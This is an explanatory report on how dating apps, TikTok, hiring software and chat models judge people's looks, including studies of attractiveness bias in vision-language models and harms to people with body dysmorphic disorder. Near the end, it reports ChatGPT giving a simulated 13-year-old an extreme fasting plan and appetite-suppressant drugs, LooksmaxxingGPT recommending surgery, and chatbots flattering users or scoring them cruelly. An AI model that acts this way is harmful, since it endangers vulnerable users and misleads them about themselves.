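A new photograph has no votes, so to score it immediately, a service has to predict the votes from the image. Photofeeler, a website where people vote on one another's pictures, built a model to do this. *Photofeeler-D3* (Kalra and Peterson, 2019) describes training the model on 1.2 million dating photographs. Voters of the opposite sex had rated how smart, trustworthy and attractive each person looked, on a scale from 0 to 3. Peterson co-founded the company and Kalra advised it.

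This model predicts how individual voters will vote, whereas most facial beauty prediction models predict a group's average score. One network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, and the software learns a separate list for each voter that represents how that person tends to vote. A smaller network combines the two lists to predict the person's vote on that photograph. To score a new photograph, the model predicts the votes of 200 randomly chosen voters and averages them. In a trial on about 25,000 pictures of men, its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the real scores, compared with 0.39 for a model that predicted the average directly.

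Once the model had been trained on the full collection, its attractiveness scores correlated with the voters' at 0.82 for pictures of women and 0.74 for pictures of men. The correlation was 0.81 on the London Set, the 102 faces that Grandas and colleagues later used to test chat models. GPT-5.3 had a rank correlation of about 0.75 on the same faces. The two figures use different kinds of correlation, but the specialised model from 2019 evidently compares well with a much newer general one.

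Kalra and Peterson advertise that their model is as accurate as 10 human votes, but that figure is an average over the three traits. For attractiveness alone, the model was worth between five and six votes, or about three once the company had corrected the votes for each voter's habits.

They also stress that the model rates photographs, not people. Someone choosing a profile picture needs to know which of their own pictures is best, and doesn't need to know how they compare with other people. But the reported correlations come from pictures of many different people, so a model could score well by recognising which people are attractive and still be poor at choosing between pictures of the same person.

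Dating apps have since added their own photo pickers. Tinder began rolling out Photo Selector in July 2024. According to Fortune (2024), the tool finds pictures of the user on their phone by matching their face, and leaves out group photographs. In March 2026 Tinder announced Photo Insights, which suggests pictures based on their quality, composition and how well they represent the user (Global Dating Insights, *Tinder’s New AI Features Scan Camera Rolls for “Vibe” Insights*).

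Bumble's *Providing feedback on your photos* describes a more limited tool. It detects general features, such as whether a picture is a selfie or was taken outdoors, and gives tips that only the user can see. One tip is to remove pictures in which sunglasses hide the face, according to Global Dating Insights' *Bumble Releases AI Profile and Photo Feedback Tools*. Such tips can help someone get more matches without rating their face. A photo picker trained on which pictures attract likes could end up rating faces even if its makers didn't intend it to.

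Other apps use faces to choose matches. According to *Robots for Romance*, Iris users start by rating faces from a library, and the software learns their preferences and rates the faces of possible partners. Iris says it introduces two people only if each person's model predicts that they will probably say yes to the other. SciMatch, a similar app, offers to find people who resemble a user's celebrity crush, and claims in its App Store listing to predict "real chemistry" from facial compatibility. People's agreement about which faces are attractive is not evidence that two faces can be compatible.

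Iris at least tries to predict each user's private taste, so it doesn't have to give anyone a single rank. But in the Vienna study, shared taste accounted for more of the stable differences than private taste did. So someone whom most people find unattractive would fall below most users' cut-offs and get few introductions, without ever seeing a score.

### TikTok's feed

Looks can also affect how many people see a video. TikTok's main feed, For You, shows users videos selected by its software, mostly from people they don't follow. In March 2020, The Intercept's *Invisible Censorship* published internal guidelines that told moderators to keep certain videos out of that feed. The grounds included "ugly facial looks", "too many wrinkles", an "obvious beer belly" and signs of poverty such as a cracked wall. TikTok's stated concern was that such videos could make new users less likely to stay.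 The guidelines treated this concern as especially important when a person was the video's only focus.

A TikTok spokesman, Josh Gartner, called the rules "an early blunt attempt at preventing bullying" and said they were already out of use when The Intercept obtained them. The Intercept replied that the document never mentions bullying, and its sources said the rules had applied until at least late 2019. The company's explanation is hard to believe because the document explicitly refers to keeping new users, but the company may be right that the rules were no longer in use.

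In October 2024, after 14 state attorneys general had investigated TikTok, reporters were able to read redacted passages in Kentucky's complaint by copying and pasting the text. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) describes an internal report that found "a high volume of … not attractive subjects" in the main feed. Kentucky alleges that TikTok then changed its algorithm to show fewer of them. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* quotes the state's claim that this promoted "a narrow beauty norm" even though it could harm young users.

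TikTok's spokesman Alex Haurek said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". A judge sealed the complaint after the passages became public. The phrase about unattractive subjects comes from TikTok's own report, but the account of what the company did next comes from its opponent in a lawsuit. That account doesn't include how TikTok identified unattractive people. Software may have scored their faces, or moderators may have labelled them, as they were told to in the 2020 guidelines. The two sets of documents might describe the same period, so they don't show that TikTok kept up the practice for years.

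### Asked for or hidden

Someone who asks ChatGPT for a score knows about it and can try another photograph, ask a friend instead or decide that a chatbot's opinion doesn't matter, but someone whom a platform ranks can do none of this. A Tinder user with few matches in 2016 couldn't tell whether the cause was their face, a badly lit picture or a lack of people nearby. SiliconANGLE's *Tinder plays cupid, only showing you people it thinks deserve your unattractiveness* (2016) complained that users would never learn their rating. The Fast Company reporter saw his rating only because he visited Tinder's offices.

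Telling every Tinder user their hidden score would have made the system more open, but it would probably have made many of them miserable. Platforms could instead explain what affects a ranking without giving individual scores. This is closer to what Çeldir, Cho and Hwang recommend, who ask dating services to be more transparent about their algorithms.

Platforms' existing rankings of people don't justify chatbot scores. Scoring a selfie doesn't tell anyone their position in a feed, and refusing to score it doesn't change that position.

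A chat assistant can also produce hidden scores, whether someone uploads a classmate's photograph or a dating service runs all its members' pictures through the model. In either case, the request would look ordinary, even though none of the people pictured had asked for a score.

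## What happens when looks enter hiring and other selection?

An employer can choose people partly by their looks without asking for an attractiveness score. Recruiters did this long before they had software, so research on human judgements gives a baseline for assessing what AI models do.

### The human baseline

In the classic demonstration of the halo effect, published in 1972, the psychologists Karen Dion, Ellen Berscheid and Elaine Walster showed 60 students photographs of an attractive, an average and an unattractive person, and asked what each was probably like. The students rated the attractive people's personalities as more socially desirable, with an average score of 65.4 compared with 56.3 for the unattractive people. They also expected the attractive people to have better jobs and happier marriages, though not to be better parents.

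The students saw only a photograph, while an employer usually has a CV as well. In 2003, Megumi Hosoda, Eugene Stone-Romero and Gwen Coats pooled experiments on hiring, promotion and similar decisions, and found that attractive candidates still did better, by 0.37 standard deviations on average. Giving evaluators more job-relevant information did not clearly reduce this advantage.

In a 1994 study, the economists Daniel Hamermesh and Jeff Biddle looked for a similar effect in earnings, using American and Canadian household surveys in which interviewers had rated each person's looks. Among otherwise similar workers, men with below-average looks earned about 9% less than average-looking men, and men with above-average looks earned about 5% more. For women the penalty was about 5% and the premium about 4%. Faces may not fully explain such gaps. In 2016 the sociologists Jaclyn Wong and Andrew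 Penner found that attractive Americans earned roughly 20% more than average-looking ones, but the gap shrank once they accounted for grooming.

A recent estimate for business graduates is much smaller. Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, used software to score the attractiveness of MBA graduates' LinkedIn photographs. Men who scored one standard deviation higher earned 1.4% more in their first post-MBA job, after allowing for race, age, school and several other differences. The link was weaker for women.

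This figure is probably too low. A data company estimated each salary from facts such as job title, employer and location, so the data leave out any extra pay an attractive person gets over a colleague in the same job. The attractiveness scores came from software by Liang and colleagues, whose collection of faces was rated by 60 young Asian volunteers. American employers may see these graduates differently, and errors in the scores would make the link with pay look weaker than it is.

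Alvero and colleagues asked 570 American adults to assess applicants for a customer service job from a photograph and written qualifications. For eight of the profiles, one group saw real faces and another saw AI-generated faces that people had rated very attractive (5.75 on a 7-point scale, against 2.99 for the real ones). Both groups saw the same qualifications. The AI faces raised hireability ratings by only 0.16 points out of 7, and the share of applicants invited to an interview barely changed (84.8% against 82.5%). In a separate test, people usually recognised these faces as AI-generated, which may have weakened the halo effect.

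The attractive faces also affected how participants judged other applicants. Everyone assessed the same twelve real people, mixed in with the eight profiles. Participants who saw the AI faces invited 72.5% of these people to an interview, compared with 77.4% among those who saw only real faces. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the AI faces differed from the real ones in polish as well as attractiveness. If the effect is real, an applicant's chances depend partly on how attractive the other applicants are.

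### Seven models and a beauty filter

In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) tested whether multimodal models also respond to looks. They used seven small open models, which anyone can download: Gemma 3, Phi 3.5, DeepSeek, Molmo, Qwen2, Pixtral and LLaVA 1.5. The models have 4 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

The researchers used photographs of 462 people with neutral expressions, identical clothes and plain backgrounds, and made a second version of each with a popular selfie app's beauty filter, for a total of 924 pictures. This let them compare each person with themselves. Attractive and unattractive people could also differ in age, weight or ethnicity, so comparing the two groups would not isolate the effect of attractiveness. In an earlier study, at least 25 people had rated each picture. Raters found 96.1% of the faces more attractive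 with the filter and none less attractive, and the filter did not significantly change how they perceived anyone's sex or race.

Each model answered 91 two-option questions about every picture: 39 about jobs, 41 about traits and 11 about conditions such as being rich or poor. One prompt asked for the model's best estimate: "Is the person in the picture (a) confident or (b) insecure". The model could reply only with a letter. Because models can favour an option for its position, the researchers used four orderings of each question and ran each one three times, which produced 12 answers per question and picture and more than seven million in total.

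For each picture, the researchers calculated how often the model chose a particular option, such as "confident". They counted a question as affected if these shares differed between filtered and original pictures by more than chance would easily explain (p < 0.01).

Gulati and colleagues report in their abstract that attractiveness affected 86.2% of the questions on average, with a halo effect in 94.8% of those that offered a good trait and a bad one. In the detailed results, these figures are 83.8% and 92.6%, and the results for individual models match these lower averages. The 92.6% is still slightly too high, because it includes four cases in which the filter made a model choose the bad trait more often. Without them, the filter made models choose the good trait more often in 210 of 231 combinations of model and question, or 91%.

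Small and large effects count equally in these percentages. The table shows how often six of the models chose the good trait for the original pictures and for the filtered ones.

| Model | Professional (not amateur) | Trustworthy (not untrustworthy) | Honest (not sleazy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 10% → 54% | 48% → 79% | 67% → 72% |
| Phi 3.5 | 25% → 75% | 46% → 61% | 83% → 90% |
| DeepSeek | 63% → 77% | 72% → 80% | 84% → 82% |
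| Molmo | 51% → 61% | 66% → 76% | 62% → 63% |
| Qwen2 | 36% → 72% | 64% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
| Pixtral | 22% → 65% | 67% → 87% | 79% → 90% |

On average, the filter raised "professional" by 33 percentage points, "trustworthy" by 16 and "honest" by only 4. Employers would have most reason to worry about "professional", since recruiters might well use that word in a prompt.

The filter also affected 91% of choices between a job in which looks help and one in which they matter less, such as salesperson or product inspector. It affected 74% of choices between jobs paired by gender stereotype, such as chief executive or secretary. These percentages include changes in either direction, so they don't show that filtered faces got the better job.

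The filter changed all seven models' answers more for women's faces than for men's. In five models, it also widened the differences between the answers for women and men. Its effect tended to be stronger for middle-aged people than for older people, and weaker for Asian and Black people than for other groups. In three models, the filter reduced the differences between ethnic groups, perhaps because beauty filters make faces more alike.

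Gulati and colleagues conclude that attractiveness influences the models about as much as sex, age and race do. Answers differed by sex in 76% of the questions, by age in 69% and by race in 62%. The comparison with sex is reasonable, because the tests for attractiveness and sex both used all 924 pictures. But the test for race used only 600 pictures and the test for age only 324, so both were more likely to miss small differences.

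### Does the test create the bias?

Some of the differences might disappear if a model could reply that a photograph doesn't show whether someone is confident or insecure, rather than having to choose one. In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) instead asked five small open models yes-or-no questions about whether people in about 5,000 photographs had each of 100 personality traits. They worded every question in five ways. Every model's answers differed between groups for at least 98 of the traits, on average across sex, race, age and skin tone.

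So such biases don't depend on making a model choose between opposite traits. But the researchers counted a model as biased on a trait if any one of the five wordings produced a difference at the 5% significance level. With five independent tests, an unbiased model would be counted as biased on about 23% of the traits by chance (1 − 0.95^5). The models were counted as biased on far more traits than that, but the study didn't test attractiveness, and its questions didn't allow "can't tell" as an answer either.

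Forced choice is also less of a problem in a test meant to be relevant to hiring, because a recruiter who asks a model to pick ten applicants out of 200 is forcing it to choose.

The size of the models is a more serious limitation. Gulati and colleagues left out GPT-4 because the photographs' licences forbid sending them to commercial services, and because the model often refused to answer questions about a single face. Larger commercial models may be less biased, and Kramer's test of the halo effect in ChatGPT gave a result only slightly above chance. Still, unbiased answers to obvious questions are weak evidence that a model has no hidden preferences. Gulati and colleagues cite research in which training on human feedback reduced language models' explicit biases much more than their implicit ones.

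The filter also changes more than attractiveness. The researchers say that beauty filters can make people look younger. If the filter also smooths skin, a model could mistake the result for make-up, good health or a better camera. This may partly explain why "professional" changed so much, since a polished picture can look professional whoever is in it. The existing ratings would allow a stricter test, because if attractiveness is the cause, a model's answers should change most for the people whose ratings rose most, even after allowing for how old they look.

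Research on image generators suggests that the filter is only part of the explanation. In *When Algorithms Play Favorites*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2025) studied 13,200 generated faces and found that the generators tended to link attractiveness with intelligence and trustworthiness. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) examines the same kind of link in two versions of Stable Diffusion. A model that assesses applicants is a different kind of system, but it may learn similar associations from similar pictures and captions.

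### Applications with photographs

The models in the filter experiment saw a face and nothing else. A real application also contains qualifications, which could outweigh the photograph.

*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) tested how nine of the most capable AI models available chose between pairs of pictures when selecting a job candidate, a product, a house or a hotel. An AI image editor had repeatedly revised some of the pictures, guided by another model's feedback on which version it preferred. The edits could change the lighting or background, but job candidates had to remain recognisable. Across the four tasks, the edits significantly changed the choices of both the models and 154 human participants. Making the pictures' settings more alike reduced the effect on the models but didn't remove it.

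Capable models therefore respond to how a picture looks when they have little other information. But the edits changed the overall presentation, not just the person's looks, so the result could be due to a tidy office in the background as much as to the face.

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, included qualifications. They used American population statistics to create 60,800 realistic résumés for five occupations, and had models score them with and without a photograph. They then divided the effect of an applicant's sex or race on the score into three parts:

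*total effect = effect through qualifications + effect through name and address + direct effect*

Suppose men score 3 points higher than women on average. If 2 of those points come from longer work experience and none from names or addresses, the direct effect of sex is 1 point. A study that used this breakdown found patterns of discrimination that a comparison of overall scores would not show, but it measured the effects of sex and race, not attractiveness.

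A small pilot by Alvero and colleagues suggests that models sometimes ignore the picture. The researchers gave frontier models the applications from their hiring experiment, but replaced some photographs with irrelevant images. The models could describe the images when asked, but didn't consistently use them in their hiring judgements. The researchers treated this as a technical check rather than a finding, and did not run the full experiment.

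None of these studies measured whether a commercial model favors attractive applicants over equally qualified but less attractive ones. Researchers could test this by attaching photographs of different people to the same CV and counting how often the model shortlists each. The people pictured would be matched for age, sex and ethnicity but differ in rated attractiveness.

### Why refusing to score isn't enough

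None of the 91 questions asked how attractive anyone was. A model trained to refuse every request for an attractiveness score could still call the same person more professional in a filtered picture, because that training needn't change how it answers other questions.

Even a small preference can have a large effect when few applicants succeed. Suppose a model gives applicants scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the better-looking half get 2 extra points because of their photographs. If the employer interviews the top half, about 54% of the better-looking applicants get an interview, compared with 46% of the others. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, the rates are about 6.0% and 4.0%, so better-looking applicants are one and a half times as likely as the others to get an interview.

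American regulators have long used a "four-fifths rule", which treats a group's selection rate as a sign of possible discrimination if it is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. In the second case the ratio is about two thirds, so the employer would fail the test if it applied to looks.

The most reliable remedy is to remove photographs before giving the applications to the model. This takes little effort, and it also prevents the model from using the photograph to infer sex, race or age. It doesn't work for video interviews, because the recording shows the applicant's face.

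### HireVue

The American company HireVue sells software for video interviews in which applicants record answers to set questions. The software used to analyse applicants' facial movements, speech and choice of words, and combine these into a score for the employer. In a presentation of their research, Guenzel and colleagues quote HireVue's claim that its video assessments gave "excellent insight into attributes like social intelligence" and personality.

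In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate HireVue. It argued that the company's assessments were biased and impossible to verify, and that HireVue was deceiving people by denying that it used facial recognition. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis from new assessments. The company said its research had found that visual analysis added little to what the software could learn from language. The Commission had not ordered the change, and HireVue continued to analyse what applicants said.

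HireVue's software could have learned to favour good-looking applicants, though the company didn't advertise an attractiveness score and nothing in this history shows that the software had this bias. If managers rate attractive employees more highly, software trained on those ratings can learn to score attractive faces higher, even if nobody programs it to consider looks. Removing facial analysis prevents this, but the applicant's face can still influence a recruiter who watches the recording.

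### Predicting careers from faces

Guenzel and colleagues studied whether software could predict careers from a single photograph. They used LinkedIn pictures of 96,909 people who graduated from leading American MBA programmes between 2000 and 2023. An existing algorithm estimated each person's "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Its developers had trained it on photographs of volunteers who had filled in personality questionnaires. The algorithm's estimates correlated with the volunteers' answers at only 0.14 to 0.36, accounting for 2% to 13% of the variation in those answers.

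The researchers compared the fifth of graduates with the most "desirable" estimated personalities to the fifth with the least. "Desirable" here means whichever combination of traits best predicts the outcome being studied. Extraversion, for example, was associated with higher pay but also with attending a lower-ranked school. In their first job, men in the top fifth earned 8.4% more than men in the bottom fifth, and women earned 11.8% more than their counterparts. After the researchers adjusted for attractiveness, race, age, school and features of the photograph, the gaps were 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women.

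If attractiveness is normally distributed, the pay gap between the most and least attractive fifths of men would be about 3.9%, nearly as large as the 4.3% gap for personality. Guenzel and colleagues describe the link between attractiveness and men's pay as much smaller, at 1.4%, but that figure is for a difference of one standard deviation. The averages of the top and bottom fifths are about 2.8 standard deviations apart.

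The personality estimates may also partly reflect attractiveness. The researchers could control only for attractiveness as their software measured it, and Alvero and colleagues found that a model trained on the same face collection matched American adults' ratings only moderately. If employers prefer certain faces, software could predict careers from those faces without measuring personality. Using such predictions would help employers continue this lookism more efficiently.

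In a newer version, Guenzel and colleagues (2026) also report that people earn more when their estimated traits suit their occupation. That fits the personality explanation better, but employers could also expect a salesperson to look different from an engineer.

Gizmodo called the research "AI phrenology", after the discredited practice of judging character from the shape of the skull. The comparison is fair as a warning, but the researchers did test their estimates against people's careers. They say they don't advocate using the method in hiring. They point out that an employer could adjust it to select equal shares of each sex and race, yet still reject people within each group for facial features they can hardly change. Someone who worked hard to become more conscientious might get no credit, because their face would look the same.

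Most of the variation in careers also remains unexplained. An average difference of 4% between two large groups of graduates is of very little use in predicting which of two applicants will do the job better.

### What the law covers

Few laws mention looks, and laws on automated hiring mostly regulate how employers use software rather than forbid them to consider appearance.

| Law | What it covers | Does it reach an attractiveness score? |
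|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III, point 4(a) | AI intended for recruitment, including software that filters applications or evaluates candidates | Yes, as a high-risk use, but it doesn't ban the score |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(f) | Ban on inferring emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons | No, unless the software also infers emotions |
| France, Labour Code, Article L1132-1 | Ban on discrimination because of physical appearance | Yes, if it affects the decision |
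| Washington DC, Human Rights Act, § 2-1402.11 | Ban on employment discrimination because of personal appearance | Yes, if it affects the decision |
| New York City, Administrative Code § 8-107 | Height and weight, since November 2023 | Only if height or weight affects the score |
| New York City, Local Law 144 of 2021 | Annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, and notice to applicants | It can reach the tool, but the audit covers sex, race and ethnicity |
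| US Civil Rights Act, Title VII | Race, colour, religion, sex and national origin | Only through one of those traits |

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk hiring system must manage its risks, check its data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. An employer must tell applicants that it uses the system. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. If an employer ranks applicants with a general chat assistant that its provider did not intend for recruitment, the employer could take on the provider's duties under Article 25, because it has changed the system's purpose. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law restricts decisions with significant effects that software makes without human involvement.

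France's law applies most clearly to attractiveness scores. It covers recruitment, pay, promotion and dismissal, and prohibits indirect discrimination as well as deliberate rejection. Article L1133-1 makes an exception for genuine and essential job requirements, which could include an actor's appearance but would rarely include an accountant's.

Washington's definition of personal appearance includes "bodily condition or characteristics" as well as dress and grooming. Employers may set dress and grooming standards if they apply them to everyone for a reasonable business purpose. A low score for someone's face would be hard to defend as such a standard.

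New York City's rule on weight could matter even for software that analyzes only faces, because a face can show that someone is heavy. Park and He found that labels for larger body size counted against women in models trained on CelebA. An employer that used such a model might therefore discriminate by weight without recording anyone's weight.

Title VII can apply indirectly because, as Yu and colleagues explain, applicants can challenge a seemingly neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice as necessary for the job. Black applicants, for example, could challenge an attractiveness score that rated them lower as a group. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give these cases less priority, but applicants can still sue.

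Rejected applicants would also need evidence. In France, Article L1134-1 requires them to present facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer must then justify its decision. An attractiveness score in the employer's records would be an obvious example. If a model favors good-looking people without stating a score, an applicant may need someone to run the same application through it many times with different photographs.

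## What does being scored do to people, and who is most at risk?

Someone who uploads a selfie and asks for a score will read the answer, whereas rejected job applicants may never learn that a model judged their looks. No published experiment appears to have compared how people feel after a chat model scores their attractiveness with how they feel without a score. The Korea Times also reports that no direct research yet shows that AI beauty ratings cause harm such as severe dieting.

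The best evidence on cause and effect comes from experiments with invented ratings, though these only resemble a chatbot user's experience. Surveys are weaker evidence because they can't separate causes from effects. Clinicians and individual users describe chatbots and rating apps directly, but their accounts can't establish how common a reaction is or whether the score caused it.

### Experiments with invented ratings

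In *Don't Trust the Competition*, Bradshaw (2017) told 148 heterosexual American students that they were testing a dating website that matched equally attractive people. A researcher photographed them and pretended to send the pictures to another university. Some students then saw ten low scores, averaging 3.6 out of 9, supposedly from ten men or ten women. The rest saw an error message. After about ten minutes of unrelated tasks, everyone rated how desirable the opposite sex found them, from 1 to 7.

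| Supposed raters | Women's average answer | Men's average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten men | 3.84 | 5.14 |
| Ten women | 4.58 | 4.61 |
| Nobody | 4.95 | 4.80 |

Women who thought men had given them low scores felt much less desirable than unrated women. The gap was 1.1 points, about one standard deviation, but the groups averaged fewer than 30 women. No other difference from the unrated students was clear.

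This result is a little less alarming than it looks. Whether men find you attractive is partly a question of fact, and a woman who has just seen ten men's low scores has a reason to change her answer. The ratings didn't significantly change how attractive the students found themselves, although Bradshaw admits that the questionnaire mostly measured whether they enjoyed looking at themselves. The experiment can't show how long the effect lasts, because the researchers told the students at the end of the session that the ratings were fake.

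Bradshaw describes two experiments from 2010 in which Pass, Lindenberg and Park had people fill in a questionnaire, and a computer then gave them an invented score for their value as a partner. Low scores reduced people's self-esteem in the moment. Low scores for physical attractiveness reduced women's self-esteem but not men's. Neither experiment changed how desirable people believed they were, so a computer's score can apparently hurt people even when it doesn't change that belief.

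*Heterosexual Rejection and Mate Choice* reports the opposite pattern to these results. Its participants met members of the opposite sex and then received invented reports of how many wanted to talk to them again. Rejection lowered men's sense of their own desirability and had no significant effect on women's. Both findings could be right, because being turned down after a conversation is different from getting a low score for a photograph. Bradshaw's volunteers were also college students with an average age of 19, who may react differently from a 14-year-old boy who has paid an app to assess his jawline.

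The closest study of a real product is much weaker. Agrawal, Kondai and Vemuri (2025), in *Psychological Effect of AI driven marketing tools for beauty/facial feature enhancement*, surveyed people who had used a face-analysis tool from Qoves, the company that ran the comparison of chat models with human raters. Seventy-five people used a 2021 version that listed their flaws bluntly and recommended cosmetic corrections, and another 51 used a 2024 version that called the flaws "concerns". The researchers report that the second group felt worse, and suggest that gentler wording may not help. But they didn't assign people to the versions at random, and the second group was three years younger on average, so the difference could have many other causes. The study also had no group that went without the tool.

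Agrawal and colleagues were also interested in self-objectification, or thinking of oneself as an object for others to look at. There is better evidence on this from the review *Experimental Studies on State Self-Objectification*, in which ten lines of research found that women felt more ashamed of their bodies when experimenters put them in this frame of mind. That shame predicted restrained eating and an interest in cosmetic surgery. Asking for a score out of 10 could easily have the same effect on someone's frame of mind, but these experiments didn't test that.

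### How surprised would people be?

In one of the studies in *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness*, 270 people rated their own looks at 6.28 on average, while the experimenters rated them 5.13. The two sets of ratings barely correlated (0.17). People whom the experimenters rated lowest overestimated themselves the most, and only the top group underestimated themselves. Much of that pattern is inevitable when two ratings correlate this weakly, since people at the bottom of one will mostly be near the middle of the other. Even so, an honest score would be lower than most people expect, and the people with the lowest scores would be the most disappointed.

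Grandas and colleagues found that chat models overrate faces. Their scores may therefore be closer to what users already think of themselves, which could spare many users an unpleasant surprise. Correcting the scores would probably disappoint more users.

It is less clear that disappointment does lasting damage to most people. *Adolescents' Social Network Site Use, Peer Appearance-Related Feedback, and Body Dissatisfaction*, a survey of 11- to 18-year-olds, found no evidence that peers' comments about their looks made them less satisfied with their bodies. The researchers suggest that the effect may be limited to a vulnerable group, which an average over all teenagers would hide. *The Power of Words*, however, describes the harm from negative comments and teasing as well documented. It also reviews studies of compliments. Some found that compliments raise self-esteem, while others found that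 they increase body dissatisfaction, perhaps because any comment on someone's looks reminds them that others are judging them.

### Body dysmorphic disorder

People with body dysmorphic disorder (BDD) are the clearest example of a group that may be most at risk. They are preoccupied with a flaw in their appearance that others barely notice or can't see. The diagnostic criteria, reproduced in *Body Dysmorphic Disorder Insights in an Inpatient Psychiatric Setting*, require that the preoccupation cause serious distress or interfere with the person's life. The person must also have responded to it with repetitive behaviour or mental acts, such as mirror checking, comparing themselves with others or seeking reassurance. For someone with BDD, repeatedly asking a chatbot about their face can therefore be a symptom of the disorder.

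About 2.4% of American adults have body dysmorphic disorder (BDD) at any given time, according to *Looksmaxxing raises body dysmorphia concerns among adolescent males* (Shroff, 2026). It affects men almost as often as women. In 2013, Andri Bjornsson and colleagues reported that about two thirds of the people with BDD in two American samples had developed it before they were 18, most often at 12 or 13. When Katharine Phillips and colleagues studied 200 people with BDD in 2005, 78% had had suicidal thoughts at some point and 27.5% had attempted suicide. Many of these people were in treatment, so the rates among everyone with the disorder may be lower.

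Many people with BDD want dentists, dermatologists or surgeons to remove the flaw they perceive. *New perspectives in the treatment of body dysmorphic disorder* reports that such procedures typically have poor outcomes and often make the symptoms worse. A chatbot that politely recommends a procedure could therefore do more harm than one that makes a rude comment about someone's nose but doesn't recommend a procedure.

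*Gazing at facial features increases dissociation and decreases attractiveness ratings* describes a cycle, borrowed from research on obsessive-compulsive disorder, that psychologists use to explain why BDD persists. A distressing thought about a perceived flaw makes the person check it, for instance in a mirror. Checking brings some relief, so the person is more likely to check again. But it also keeps their attention on the flaw and strengthens the belief that something is wrong, so the thought comes back.

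Hofschröer, Vivell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Body Checking Regulate Emotions?* that the evidence for the relief is mixed. Some people may keep checking even though it makes them feel no better. The other half of the cycle has some experimental support. In the gazing study, even women without BDD gave lower attractiveness ratings after gazing at facial features. Feedback on individual facial features could encourage this kind of attention.

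People with BDD also check their appearance because they want to know how they really look. Interviewees in *A qualitative exploration of the lived experiences of Body Dysmorphic Disorder* described a strong desire "to know the truth". They would try another mirror, another angle or different lighting, and end up unsure which image to trust. They found this kind of checking more distressing than trying to hide or improve the flaw.

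### Why a chatbot suits the cycle

Friends and relatives can offer only limited reassurance about someone's looks. In *What Are the Dangers Around AI and Body Image?* (Hastings, 2025), Emily Hemendinger, who directs a programme for obsessive-compulsive disorder at the University of Colorado, gives the example of a mother who tells her son he looks fine. He thinks, "Well, I don't believe them, because they're my mom." If he keeps asking, she eventually loses patience. A chatbot has no family tie that would make him doubt its answer, and it will keep answering however often he asks. Someone who is too ashamed to ask another person can also ask a chatbot in private.

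Suppose a man who hates his nose uploads a selfie and gets a 7. He feels better for an hour, then wonders whether the soft light hid the problem. He takes another picture from the side and gets a 6. The drop may reflect only chance or the change of picture, but he sees it as evidence about his nose, and he can always take another picture to check. Averaging scores from several pictures and several runs of the model is good advice for someone who wants an accurate estimate, but for a person with body dysmorphic disorder (BDD), following it means more compulsive checking.

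A high score keeps the cycle going because the relief lasts only until the doubt returns, and because it reinforces the belief that the score was the right thing to worry about. Hemendinger expects people to have to ask more and more often for the same relief. A user who knows that chatbots flatter people has an extra reason to dismiss a 9, and may demand brutal honesty instead.

A low score feeds it more directly, because a seemingly neutral source now supports the person's existing belief that they are ugly. Hemendinger gives the example of ChatGPT confirming that someone's teeth are yellow and crooked, then listing what they need to do about it. VICE reported that LooksmaxxingGPT went further and recommended surgery.

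Her advice to relatives follows from the same reasoning. In *Why Are Teens Asking AI to Rate Their Faces?* (Behounek, 2026), she warns parents against answering a child's strong negative beliefs with "you look beautiful". She tells her own patients and friends that she won't comment on their appearance, and asks how they are feeling instead. This is one clinician's advice, and no trial has tested it on chatbots, but it fits the usual account of body dysmorphic disorder (BDD) much better than a flattering score does.

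### What clinicians report

The BDD Foundation's *How is AI impacting those with BDD?* summarises a 2025 Rolling Stone feature on people with BDD who ask AI about their looks. Some asked for the harshest possible feedback and got cruel answers. Toni Pikoos, a clinical psychologist in Melbourne, said the subject was "almost coming up in every single session" with her clients who have BDD. Many had asked AI to rate their attractiveness or suggest cosmetic improvements. She thinks they trust a chatbot because it seems to have nothing to gain, even though it may only be repeating their own insecurities back to them.

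The BDD Foundation, a British charity, sees this as a new form of reassurance seeking, in which the chatbot can provide endless validation or criticism. Its managing director, Kitty Newman, said that people with BDD are very vulnerable to harmful use of AI, and that shame makes it easier for them to turn to a screen than to a person. The charity also worries that companies could use people's photographs and confessions to advertise cosmetic treatments to them.

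Pikoos's report is good evidence that people with BDD use chatbots this way, but it can't show how common this is outside her practice or whether her clients got worse as a result. They were already ill enough to see a specialist, and some would otherwise have spent the time in front of a mirror. But unlike a mirror, a chatbot can score their looks and suggest surgery, so there is reason to suspect that it does additional harm.

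### Eating disorders

Eating disorders also involve obsessions and compulsions about appearance, but they centre on weight, shape and food. The risk from a chatbot also differs, because a diet plan can physically harm someone with anorexia within days, while a score for their face gives them little to act on.

In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT with accounts for invented 13-year-olds. ChatGPT gave one of them, a girl unhappy with her appearance, an extreme fasting plan and a list of drugs that suppress appetite. The researchers were looking for failures, so the case doesn't show how often ChatGPT responds this way.

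Psychiatric Times (2025) cites an earlier study of six AI systems, three of them image generators, in which 32% to 41% of responses contained harmful content about restricting food or distorted body image. Those systems are now very old, but the same article describes another finding that may be less dated. For ten days, 26 patients used a chatbot made for eating disorders. Many of its answers were inappropriate or wrong, but none of the patients questioned them. People who trust a chatbot's mistakes about food may well trust its opinion of their body.

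### Umax and its rivals

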